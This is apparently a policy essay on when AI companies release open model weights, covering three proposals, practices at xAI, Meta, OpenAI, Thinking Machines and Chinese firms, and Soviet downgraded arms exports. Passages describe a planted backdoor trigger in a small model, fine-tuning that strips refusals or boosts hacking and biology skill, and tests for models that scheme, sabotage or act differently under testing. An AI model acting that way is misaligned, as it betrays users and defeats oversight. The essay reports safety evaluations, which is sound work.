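Joint defence protects hosted models but not published weights, which anyone can distil. A company's only protection for those weights is their age, so the length of the delay matters a great deal. The proposal's summary includes a "predictable schedule" but does not give a number of months. If Chinese open models trail the frontier by five months, American weights published after three months would be two months ahead of them. That lead would attract users but also give Chinese developers a stronger model to learn from. Chinese developers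 would learn little from weights published after eight months, but few users would have a reason to switch to them.

The trade also works only if the companies badly want the protection. According to Just Security, they do, because the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on this. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate. If he is right, a company could get much of what it wants without publishing any weights.

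The government may not want to make the offer either. The companies have asked for an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown of development. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established firms to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, has also questioned the companies' sincerity. The Manhattan Institute's condition partly answers the objection about competition, since a company that published capable weights would be supplying its own competitors. The condition is a weaker answer if the weights are too old to compete with what the company sells.

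If a company's model fails its evaluation, it is hard to decide whether the company should keep its antitrust protection. If it keeps the protection, it has little reason to make the open version safe, and may even prefer to fail. If it loses the protection, it can no longer cooperate on security just when an evaluator has found its model dangerous. One remedy would be to let the company publish a weaker version that passes, but then someone has to decide how weak a model can be and still count as "capable".

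### A duty to publish small copies

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog", trained on the same data and then distilled from the large model. The analog could have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original, so a model with a trillion parameters would need one with 5 to 50 billion. The company would have to publish it one to three months after deploying the large model, under a licence that lets others use it freely.

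The small analog is meant for safety research. Outsiders would study it and develop methods for correcting its behaviour, which the company could then apply to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759 to train, adjust and host for three years, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. They propose a voluntary first year, followed by a mandate that regulators could enforce with fines or by suspending a company's later releases.

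The plan depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to much larger ones. The paper's main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are numbers that researchers add to a model's internal signals to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They then translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%.

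In that experiment the largest model was six times the size of the smallest. Another experiment moved vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, a ratio of at most eight. The proposed size limits imply a ratio between 20 and 200. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite similarities in how models of 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words, but similar representations do not prove that a correction will work. They acknowledge that the largest models may behave in ways that never appear in their analogs.

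If corrections do carry over, attacks may too. Someone could look for prompts that defeat the analog's safeguards, then try them on the large model. To address this, the paper proposes evaluating the analog's security before release, limiting its abilities and filtering its output, though a filter offers little protection once a user has the weights.

The paper's claims about capability are also hard to reconcile. It describes analogs as too weak to compete with the models they come from, which protects companies' income and limits misuse. But it cites compression methods that shrink very large models with less than 2% loss of capability. An analog that good would be a commercial rival to the original and nearly as dangerous. One that lost much more capability would be safer to publish, but researchers would have less reason to expect its behaviour to match the original's.

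Meta's Llama models are the paper's practical example. Millions of people downloaded them, and Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from selling access to its models. But the Llama models were Meta's leading releases, not small copies of a stronger closed product, and Meta earned its money mainly from advertising. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence of how an analog would affect a company whose income depends on selling access to its best model.

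### How the three proposals compare

| Proposal | What triggers release | Who decides | What happens if a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House ceiling | A Chinese company publishes an equally strong open model | Officials measure the level; the developer chooses whether to publish | A model above the level loses the easier route |
| Manhattan Institute trade | A date on a schedule, after an independent evaluation | The company chooses whether to join; an independent evaluator clears each model | The company cannot publish it until it passes |
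| Analog mandate | Deployment of the large model, plus one to three months | The law requires release; the company tests its own analog | The company may use the full three months to fix it |

The ceiling allows a model to be released if something equally capable is already available, whether or not the model is safe. An American model could stay below the ceiling and still be the first open model to help with a particular kind of attack. The trade with the closed companies addresses that case by requiring someone other than the model's developer to clear each release. But a failed evaluation would reduce influence by breaking the predictable schedule that is supposed to attract developers.

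The analog mandate's release deadline can conflict with its security evaluation. Upadhyay and colleagues propose penalties for companies that do not publish, but no exception for an analog that is still dangerous after three months. A company in that position would have to choose between a fine and an unsafe release. Since the company also runs the evaluation, it would have a financial reason to pass the analog.

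## What American AI companies and Beijing have held back

No American law requires AI companies to publish the weights of their older models, so companies have decided for themselves what to release. xAI promised to open each model once it had a newer one, but appears to have stopped after two. Meta waited ten weeks before releasing weights. OpenAI built a weaker model to release, and Thinking Machines made release depend on tests for added danger. Some Chinese companies publish their best models almost at once, but officials there have discussed limiting foreign access.

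### xAI's promise to release the previous model

Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to a one-generation rule. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI would open each version once the next was fully out, and he expected Grok 2 to follow within a few months.

| Model | First release | Promised date for the weights | Actual date | Lag | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | The week of 11 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 4 months | Apache 2.0 |
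| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | A few months after February 2025 | August 2025 | 8 to 12 months | xAI's own, with commercial limits |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About February 2026 | No known release | More than 21 months so far | Proprietary |

Musk announced the Grok-1 release on 11 March 2024, and developers had the weights within a week, as The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* reported. xAI's download page, *grok-1*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard one that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. In this case, xAI released the weights before announcing the model's successor, Grok-1.5, later the same month.

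The second release came after a longer delay and with more conditions. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes the model only as one the company trained and used in 2024. Grok 2 first appeared that August, so the lag was between 8 and 12 months. The weights were two generations old, since xAI had launched Grok 4 a month before publishing them. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*, the licence limited commercial products derived from the model.

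In the same post, Musk promised that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months," according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5, promises Grok 3*. In February 2026, when the six months were up, somebody asked him on X whether xAI would still open-source Grok 3, and he answered "Yes," according to TechBriefly.

xAI does not seem to have released Grok 3's weights. A year after Musk's promise, Reddit users were still complaining about the missed date, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. A directory entry checked on 8 September, *Grok 3 (retired)*, lists the licence as proprietary. Both sources are second-hand, but they agree. xAI has since open-sourced other things, including the algorithm that chooses posts for X users and, as Willison (2026) described in July, the code for its programming tool Grok Build.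 Neither includes a language model's weights.

Lost sales are a poor explanation for the delay, because xAI withdrew the hosted version of Grok 3 on 15 May 2026 and had no product left for an open copy to undercut. The company may worry that old weights would reveal methods it still uses. It may also want to avoid further legal trouble, since 37 state attorneys general had begun coordinated action over its content moderation by February. Or it may need goodwill less now that it competes at the front. By August its Grok 4.6 was level with one of OpenAI's best models on a popular index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). When Grok 2.5 came out, the founder of a Chinese security firm said that China's open models were pushing American companies to follow, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*.

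Three models from one company are weak evidence about voluntary schedules in general, but Musk kept the promise he made six days ahead, took six months to do what he had said would take "a few months", and missed the date he set half a year ahead. Only the last promise gave outsiders enough notice to plan around it. A software company that had delayed a project to build on Grok 3 would have lost most of a year, with no recourse. The Manhattan Institute's proposal addresses this weakness by offering companies antitrust protection in return for publication, so they would have something to lose if they missed a date.

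xAI's delay in releasing Grok 3 probably made little difference to safety, because attackers could use newer models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had all published by early 2026. Because of those models, Grok 3 would have won xAI few users even if it had been released on time.

### Meta's ten-week delay

Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025, then turned to closed models when Llama's performance disappointed, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It launched its new Muse line in April 2026 as a hosted product. On 10 August the company changed course again, releasing the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also promised developers access to the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2.

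| Model | First offered | Weights by 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | About 6 August | Yes, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Yes, on the day of launch |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | No |

Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.2 are the same model. The weights are in circulation, and the software company Unsloth has posted its own converted copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for people who want to run the model on their own machines.

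Large open-weight models have become easier to run. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised Nvidia chips, whereas Muse Spark Open, with twice as many parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These computers can handle the work because the model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces. Muse Spark Open was the most capable US open-weight model for less than seven weeks, until Amazon published Ergo.

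Meta first offered Muse Spark 1.2 on about 6 August, the date of Park's article *Meta Launches Muse Code AI Coding Agent Powered by Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), and released the weights 70 days later. By then, its successor had been available for 43 days through Meta's programming tool and its paid service for developers (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). In effect, Meta followed a one-generation rule and kept its promise, though the "several weeks" that iNews24 reported turned out to be nine.

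But Meta has not said that it follows such a rule, and the rule might guarantee little delay. Muse Spark 1.1 came 92 days after the first version, but 1.2 and 1.3 followed after only 28 and 27 days. If Meta had released the weights of 1.2 when 1.3 arrived, the delay would have been under four weeks. A company also decides for itself what counts as a generation. It could treat 1.3 as an update and keep 1.2 closed until a Muse Spark 2, or it could number every small improvement and release weights each month.

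The ten-week delay also adds to Meta's existing lag behind the frontier. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories, which had stronger models they considered too sensitive to release. If one of those laboratories released its weights after the same delay, they would be much more dangerous than Meta's.

Meta justifies openness mainly as a way to distribute power. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He also defends distillation. "You can learn from anything you can observe," he wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). A company that holds this view has one less reason to delay releasing its weights, since other American companies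 stay closed partly because they fear rivals will copy theirs.

Zuckerberg's August plan gave an independent board within Meta the power to review safety standards and decide on releases. Meta tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks, gave it extra safety training and concluded that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published a short document with results when it released the weights, but had not yet published the full evaluation report.

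The weaker model, Muse Glimmer, has a permissive licence, while Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, with commercial terms that let "many developers" use it for free. Such terms can put off a foreign company that reviews licences carefully.

### OpenAI and the purpose-built weaker model

OpenAI first experimented with delaying a release in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, its best model at the time. It withheld the full version of the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of abuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers.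 In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August 2019, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and published their own model the same size as GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This made a similar model available to anyone more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Few groups could repeat this today with a frontier model, but companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai can come close within months.

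OpenAI kept its later language models closed until 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had trained both for release rather than publishing old products. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger one came close to o4-mini, a small reasoning model it had sold since April. OpenAI's best model on sale at the time was o3, and it launched GPT-5 two days after releasing the open models.

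OpenAI's gpt-oss was a recent but weaker model, while Grok 2.5 was an old model that had once been xAI's best. A company that wants both influence and safety can design a purpose-built model for the hardware that foreign developers own, leave out methods it wants to keep secret, and test the model before anyone depends on it. Google also releases purpose-built models, publishing the small Gemma models while keeping its Gemini models closed. Releasing an old flagship requires no new training run, but the model was built to be sold through a hosted service, where the company could control misuse through monitoring and account bans.

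Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the frontier much.

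OpenAI has since adapted gpt-oss into another open release, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which check text against a written safety policy. Thinking Machines cites them as an example of a defence built by fine-tuning open weights. Since they are adaptations of the 2025 models, we can't infer from them whether OpenAI would open a stronger generation on a schedule.

### Testing for added danger

Thinking Machines based its decision on when to publish Inkling and Inkling-Small, released in July 2026, on whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, rather than on a calendar or the arrival of a successor. This is a ceiling rule based on danger instead of average ability. The company also considered whether Inkling might make an existing danger easier to reach, for example because it handles images and sound as well as text, or because users can customise it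 easily.

Its own staff measured the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tried direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model operates software tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, which shows whether a model distinguishes real danger from alarming words. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

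Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the models might scheme against their users, sabotage work or behave differently when they detected a test.

For the third kind of test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests, because users could remove the models' refusals after release. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

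Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test was narrower than OpenAI's. As Thinking Machines describes it, the training removed the models' unwillingness to help. OpenAI's Wallace and colleagues also trained their models to be better at the dangerous tasks, as a well-funded attacker might. Inkling could have passed Thinking Machines' test and still be an unusually good base for that further training. That seems unlikely for a model well below the frontier, but this gap will matter more as the company's models improve.

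A stronger model would also fail the basic test almost by definition. The first open model to help substantially with a pathogen adds risk, because nothing comparable is available to download. The company recognises that its approach will have to change as it nears the frontier. It proposes to widen access in stages and to consider how ready defenders are, as well as what the model can do.

The first stage might give a small group of defenders hosted access, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before the public has the model. Later stages could let vetted defenders fine-tune it, let safety researchers examine its internal workings, and give the public monitored access. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option between ordinary access and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data and get most of the benefit of openness, while the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts.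 Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so the company has a commercial reason to recommend it.

At each of these stages, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which may not be publication. A model that stays closed today could become safe to publish later if defences improve. This makes the scheme more responsive to danger than any of the fixed rules, but less useful to a developer in another country who needs to know whether the weights will be available next year. The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what would make it stop.

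Its other idea, removing documents that contain dangerous biology from the training data, could reduce the need for delay. Much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents. In early experiments, removing such documents lowered scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. If the method works on stronger models, a company could publish a nearly current model that lags only in biology. But a model that reasons well enough might work out the missing facts, and Thinking Machines calls this an open research question. The method also looks less promising for hacking, where the skill overlaps with ordinary programming.

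### Beijing's talks on foreign access

Some Chinese companies publish their strongest model with little delay. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within ten days of unveiling it. Three days after the launch, according to Scientific American, the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Open weights let other companies host the model on their own machines, so a developer short of chips publishes partly to reach customers it could not otherwise serve.

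China's larger technology companies are more selective about which models they release. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, only as a hosted service. ByteDance has published some smaller models but keeps the main models behind its popular Doubao assistant closed. Both companies have cloud businesses through which they can sell access, and they were holding models back for commercial reasons well before the government raised the subject.

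In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI companies.

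They had not decided anything. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters could not establish when or whether they would take effect. Reuters pointed to one possible design, which Chinese legal experts had discussed in May and an official court journal had summarised. Under that design, developers of basic open tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced models would need a security review, and the state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to use within China.

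Confining an open model to one country would be difficult. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreigners from using two hosted models, Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A developer has even less control over published weights, which anyone can copy. A limit on foreign access to an open model would therefore probably prevent its developer from publishing the weights at all.

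The officials reportedly wanted to protect a national asset and feared foreign attack. They worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests, and they had already taken other steps to keep Chinese AI at home, such as ordering Meta to undo its purchase of the start-up Manus. A limit adopted for either reason could still give the world time to prepare, though that was not one of the reported motives.

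Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping seemed to take the opposite position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026) thinks they read too much into one line, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

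He infers that the government did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped any of them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already monitors the platforms they would have to use to organise. He thinks a serious hacking threat to China itself is more likely to change it. Officials have to weigh that threat against the benefits open release has brought, including foreign developers' wide use of Chinese models and pressure on American companies' prices.

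The talks also matter for the ceiling that the White House was considering in the same month. If Beijing had stopped Chinese open releases, the American ceiling would have stayed fixed too, and US companies with models above it would have lost their easier route to publication just when foreign users were looking for a new supplier.

Chinese companies kept releasing models into the autumn. Z.ai, which had taken part in the talks, released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Whatever officials had decided by then did not keep the strongest Chinese open model from foreign users.

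## Soviet weapons built to a lower standard for export

For decades the Soviet Union armed much of the developing world while keeping its best weapons for itself. Between 1954 and 1985, 35 non-communist developing countries came to depend on the Soviet bloc for arms, according to the CIA's declassified study *Soviet Arms* (1985). Many received weaker versions of the weapons that Soviet front-line units used. This gap in quality lasted as long as the customers could not easily buy elsewhere. It narrowed when they lost wars or when other sellers competed for their business, and after 1991 Russia needed money so badly that it sold some customers better equipment than its own forces had.

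### The "monkey model"

The nickname "monkey model", for a weakened export version of a weapon, comes from Viktor Suvorov, the pen name of a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978. His book *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982) described simplified versions of Soviet weapons that factories could produce quickly in a major war, and that the state meanwhile sold to friendly countries. He wrote that he had compared an infantry fighting vehicle built for the Soviet army with the version for Arab customers, and had counted 63 simplifications in the latter.

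Western readers had few such witnesses. The New York Review of Books noted in its discussion of Suvorov that an earlier study of Soviet military life had relied on the Soviet military press, and that only a recent wave of emigrants had let outsiders see the army as its soldiers did. But Suvorov gave readers no way to check his count. Kirkus Reviews found his description of Soviet equipment "difficult to take too seriously" and called the book unreliable at the least. The reviewer cited Suvorov's poor grasp of economics and his silence about Soviet tactics in Afghanistan, which are reasons to doubt his judgement but don't show that he was wrong about any weapon.

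The CIA's *The Falkland Islands and Lebanon Crises* (1982), an analysis written for American officials, provides better evidence for the practice. It found that developing countries had in some cases had to buy "downgraded or stripped export versions" of advanced weapons, especially from the Soviet Union. French export versions were generally less capable too. The CIA's claim, limited to some cases, is more modest than Suvorov's and better fits the history of individual weapons.

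### What the MiG-23MS and the T-72M lacked

The MiG-23M, the main Soviet version of the MiG-23 fighter, was the first Soviet aircraft with a proven ability to track and attack targets flying below it, according to Weapons and Warfare's *MiG-23 MF/BN Flogger*. The export version, the MiG-23MS, had a simpler radar in a smaller nose, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-23MS "Flogger-E"*. The aviation writer Tom Cooper traces its weapons system to an older fighter, the MiG-21MF, in *Early MiG-23M/MS Floggers in Action* (2003). The MiG-23MS could carry only short-range missiles, so its pilot had to get close to an enemy who might already have fired.

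The T-72M was an export version of the T-72, a tank the Soviet army adopted in 1973. Its gun and laser rangefinder matched those of the T-72A, an improved Soviet version, but its turret was plain cast steel. The reference entry *T-72M* puts the tank's protection at the level of the first T-72s. Export tanks also lacked the lining that shielded Soviet crews from radiation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

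| Equipment | Soviet version | Export version |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter's radar | Could track aircraft flying below it | Older type, from the MiG-21MF |
| Fighter's missiles | Could hit targets beyond the pilot's sight | Short range only |
| Fighter's infrared search sensor | Yes | No |
| Fighter's warning of enemy radar | Yes | None on Iraq's aircraft |
| Tank's turret | Layered armour (T-72A) | Cast steel (T-72M) |
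| Tank's radiation lining | Yes | No |
| Tank's laser rangefinder | Yes | Yes |

The MiG-23MS was weak by design, and its age had little to do with it. In this respect it resembles OpenAI's purpose-built gpt-oss more than xAI's Grok 2.5. Syria received its first two in October 1973, before the MiG-23M became standard in the Soviet air force in about 1975, so the wait for a version close to the Soviet standard is a better measure of the lag. The Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies flew such a version, the MiG-23MF, from 1978, about three years after the Soviet air force adopted the MiG-23M as standard. Syria and Iraq had the MiG-23MF by 1982, up to seven years behind.

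The tank had a similar lag. The Soviet Armour Blog (2015) dates the T-72A to 1979, so a customer who took delivery of a T-72M that year got a turret six years out of date. A later export tank, the T-72M1, had layered turret armour. Information attributed to the Soviet armour research institute indicates that Soviet-built T-72M1s had the same turret as the T-72A, although many writers describe their armour as inferior. Export tanks fell behind again in 1985, when the Soviet army's T-72B went into mass production with better armour and a guided missile fired through its gun.

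Moscow protected its most advanced tanks by not selling them. By December 1984 it had sold T-72s to Algeria, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yugoslavia, but it had not exported the T-64 even to its Warsaw Pact allies, according to the CIA's *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984). A captured Soviet document from 1977, which The Soviet Armour Blog cites from a CIA report, gave the original T-72 and the T-64A the same combat rating, 1.50. It rated the newer T-64B at 2.10 and a T-72 with a laser rangefinder at 1.70, so the tank that Moscow kept for itself was rated 24% higher than the best T-72 of the time.

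Some foreign customers, however, had more modern tanks than parts of the Soviet army. New tanks went first to the divisions most likely to fight NATO in Central Europe. The CIA estimated that in 1983 about 13,100 of the roughly 13,700 tanks in the Soviet Far East were T-62s or older models. Syrian crews with T-72s therefore had more modern tanks than nearly all Soviet crews on the Chinese border.

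Customers noticed the lower standard. Iraq had hoped the MiG-23 would match the American F-14s that Iran had ordered, but Cooper describes Iraqi pilots as terribly disappointed. The MiG-23MS fighters were poorly suited to intercepting aircraft, so the Iraqi air force at first gave them to the command that supported ground troops. When war with Iran began in September 1980, Iraq's attack version of the MiG-23 also lacked a radar warning receiver, so pilots often learned too late that a long-range missile was approaching. Iranian F-14s shot down eleven of these aircraft on four days in October.

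Iraq then changed its tactics, keeping its MiG-23s within 50 kilometres of the front under close ground control. Pairs of them lured Iranian fighters toward anti-aircraft guns, missile batteries or waiting interceptors. These tactics made up for only part of the aircraft's weakness. They worked against Iran's older Phantoms, but after Iran brought in F-14s, the Iraqis stopped flying so far forward.

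### Egypt from 1967 to 1976

In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours, and the Soviet Union replaced the aircraft. No Western government would have armed Egypt on that scale, so the Soviet position looked very strong. Moscow gained the use of Egyptian ports and airfields and sent thousands of advisers.

But Egypt's weakness also gave it leverage over the Soviet Union, which could not let its main Arab ally collapse. In January 1970, when Israeli aircraft were bombing deep inside Egypt, President Gamal Abdel Nasser flew to Moscow and asked for Soviet crews to run his air defences. According to Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian newspaper editor close to him, Nasser threatened to resign in favour of a president who would deal with the Americans. The Soviet leaders sent missile units and fighter pilots.

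Egypt also asked for the MiG-23 that year, and Moscow refused. Cooper notes that Soviet factories were not yet producing the aircraft, so the refusal is poor evidence of a deliberate lag. Further requests from Egypt and Iraq led to the weaker MiG-23MS in early 1973, but Syria got it first. Egypt received eight in early 1974, about four years after its first request.

Nasser died in September 1970. His successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted arms for a war to recover the Sinai peninsula from Israel. The Soviet leaders were seeking better relations with the United States and delayed several of his requests. For a time the delay gave the Soviets leverage. Sadat had publicly called 1971 the "year of decision", but it passed without a war.

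In July 1972 Sadat ordered the Soviet military advisers to leave, about 15,000 people by common estimates. Moscow continued major deliveries rather than punish him by stopping supplies, and this let Egypt prepare for the war of October 1973, according to the CIA. Over the following months Egypt received more modern tanks, mobile anti-aircraft missiles and Scud missiles able to reach Israeli cities. Sadat obtained more by expelling the advisers than he had by asking. He had let the Soviet navy keep using Egyptian ports, so the Soviet leaders still had something to lose.

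After the war Sadat moved toward the United States, and in 1975 Moscow curtailed arms shipments to make him reconsider. This time he had other potential suppliers. In late 1975 Egypt put its new MiG-23s into storage while it waited for more French Mirage fighters. In 1976 and 1977 Sadat closed the Soviet military facilities, cancelled the friendship treaty with Moscow and looked to the West for arms.

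Leaving was still hard, because Egypt had a large fleet of older MiGs that needed spare parts. China supplied parts and technical help in 1978 in exchange for several aircraft, including six MiG-23s. The United States took twelve more, along with other Soviet equipment, and provided weapons and spares in return. Egypt fitted American Sidewinder missiles to its MiG-21s. According to Cooper, one of these MiG-21s shot down a Libyan MiG-23MS, a newer Soviet fighter, in 1979.

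The aircraft that went to the United States ended up with an air force unit that studied enemy technology. A lower export standard guarded against this, among other dangers. The Americans could learn a good deal about how the MiG-23 flew, but this one had the radar and weapons system of the MiG-21MF, so studying them would not have revealed how those in the Soviet version worked.

Sadat turned to Washington only partly for better weapons. The United States could press Israel to return the Sinai, while the Soviet Union had no relations with Israel and nothing to bargain with. The CIA's *The USSR and the Third World*, written in the mid-1980s, identified Israeli concessions as the greatest need of potential Arab clients. So Moscow might have lost Egypt even if it had promptly sold Sadat its best aircraft.

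Of the 35 countries in the CIA's survey, seven had stopped relying on Soviet bloc arms by 1985. Four stopped after a coup or an attempted coup, and Bangladesh did so under a new president. The other two, Egypt and Somalia, stopped largely because Moscow had interrupted deliveries to make them change their policies. Moscow cut off Somalia over its claim to the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia, and in 1977 the Somali president expelled the Soviet advisers and closed their bases.

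A list of departures shows that a supplier could lose a client by interrupting its supplies, but not how often clients quietly gave way to keep them. That is a question for statistical studies of arms and influence. In 1980 Moscow also stopped arms shipments to Iraq, hoping to win influence in Iran. Iran rebuffed it, and Moscow resumed the shipments the following year. By 1982 Iraq was buying the better MiG-23MF.

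### Syria after the air defeat of 1982

Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 and fought Syrian forces there. On 9 June its aircraft attacked Syria's Soviet-built missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, and Syria sent up 54 fighters to stop a second wave. By the CIA's count, Israel shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft in a few days, with virtually no losses of its own in air combat. Syrian sources acknowledge losing 85 aircraft but claim to have destroyed 21 Israeli aircraft and helicopters.

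The lower export standard probably explains little of this result. Cooper counts only four MiG-23MS among Syria's losses in the fighting of 1981 and 1982. On 9 June Syria also lost three of the better MiG-23MFs, whose pilots claimed three victories. Israel had radar aircraft to guide its pilots, missiles that homed in on Syrian radars, and heavy jamming. One Syrian pilot recalled that his radar went black when he came within 10 to 15 kilometres of the enemy. Israeli crews were also much better trained.

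The Syrians nevertheless blamed their weapons. The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) took this as a sign that the Syrians were not dealing with their own mistakes. But some of their complaints were fair. Another CIA list of lessons from the war recorded that T-72s had exploded because their automatic loaders left ammunition exposed. Soviet crews used the same loader, so the flaw was in the original design, and Syria's defeat had revealed it to every NATO army.

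Moscow had to repair both its reputation and its alliance. In December 1982 American analysts found 19 T-72s at a Syrian storage site, probably part of a group of 57 that had arrived by sea, according to the CIA's *Delivery of T-72 Tanks* (1982). By April 1984 Syria had received replacements for all its lost aircraft, at least two squadrons of a newer MiG-23 model, new radars and an automated command system. It also had two units of long-range SA-5 anti-aircraft missiles and at least nine launchers for SS-21 ground-to-ground missiles. Moscow had not previously delivered either missile outside the Warsaw Pact.

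The defeat had thus shortened the lag, but the Soviet armed forces had already been operating the SA-5 since the late 1960s and the SS-21 since the mid-1970s. The CIA thought that both had marginal military value to Syria and that Moscow had sent them mainly to mend relations. It expected Israel to keep its superiority and probably widen it, because Syria still had too few skilled technicians and competent officers.

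Soviet crews also ran the SA-5 sites. Moscow gave Syria the benefit of an advanced system but kept control of it, as a company does when it offers its best AI model only as a hosted service. Closing the gap this way took many personnel. More than 5,500 Soviet troops served in Syria, operating the newest equipment and training Syrians on the rest. The CIA's *Soviet and East European Military Transfers to Non-Communist LDCs* (1983) reports that the number of Soviet and East European military specialists across the non-communist developing world reached a record 20,000 in 1982, double the number five years earlier, and links the rise to more sophisticated weapons.

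Syria still defied Moscow when it wanted to. It helped Iran against Iraq, backed rivals of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and followed its own policy in Lebanon. Syria did depend on the Soviet Union, because no other country was willing and able to supply the arms it thought it needed, but Moscow had no other ally of equal value in the region. The CIA reported that Soviet officials had told American academics that Moscow would have no choice but to support Syria in a crisis. The Soviet navy got access to Syrian ports, a more tangible return than any influence over Syrian policy.

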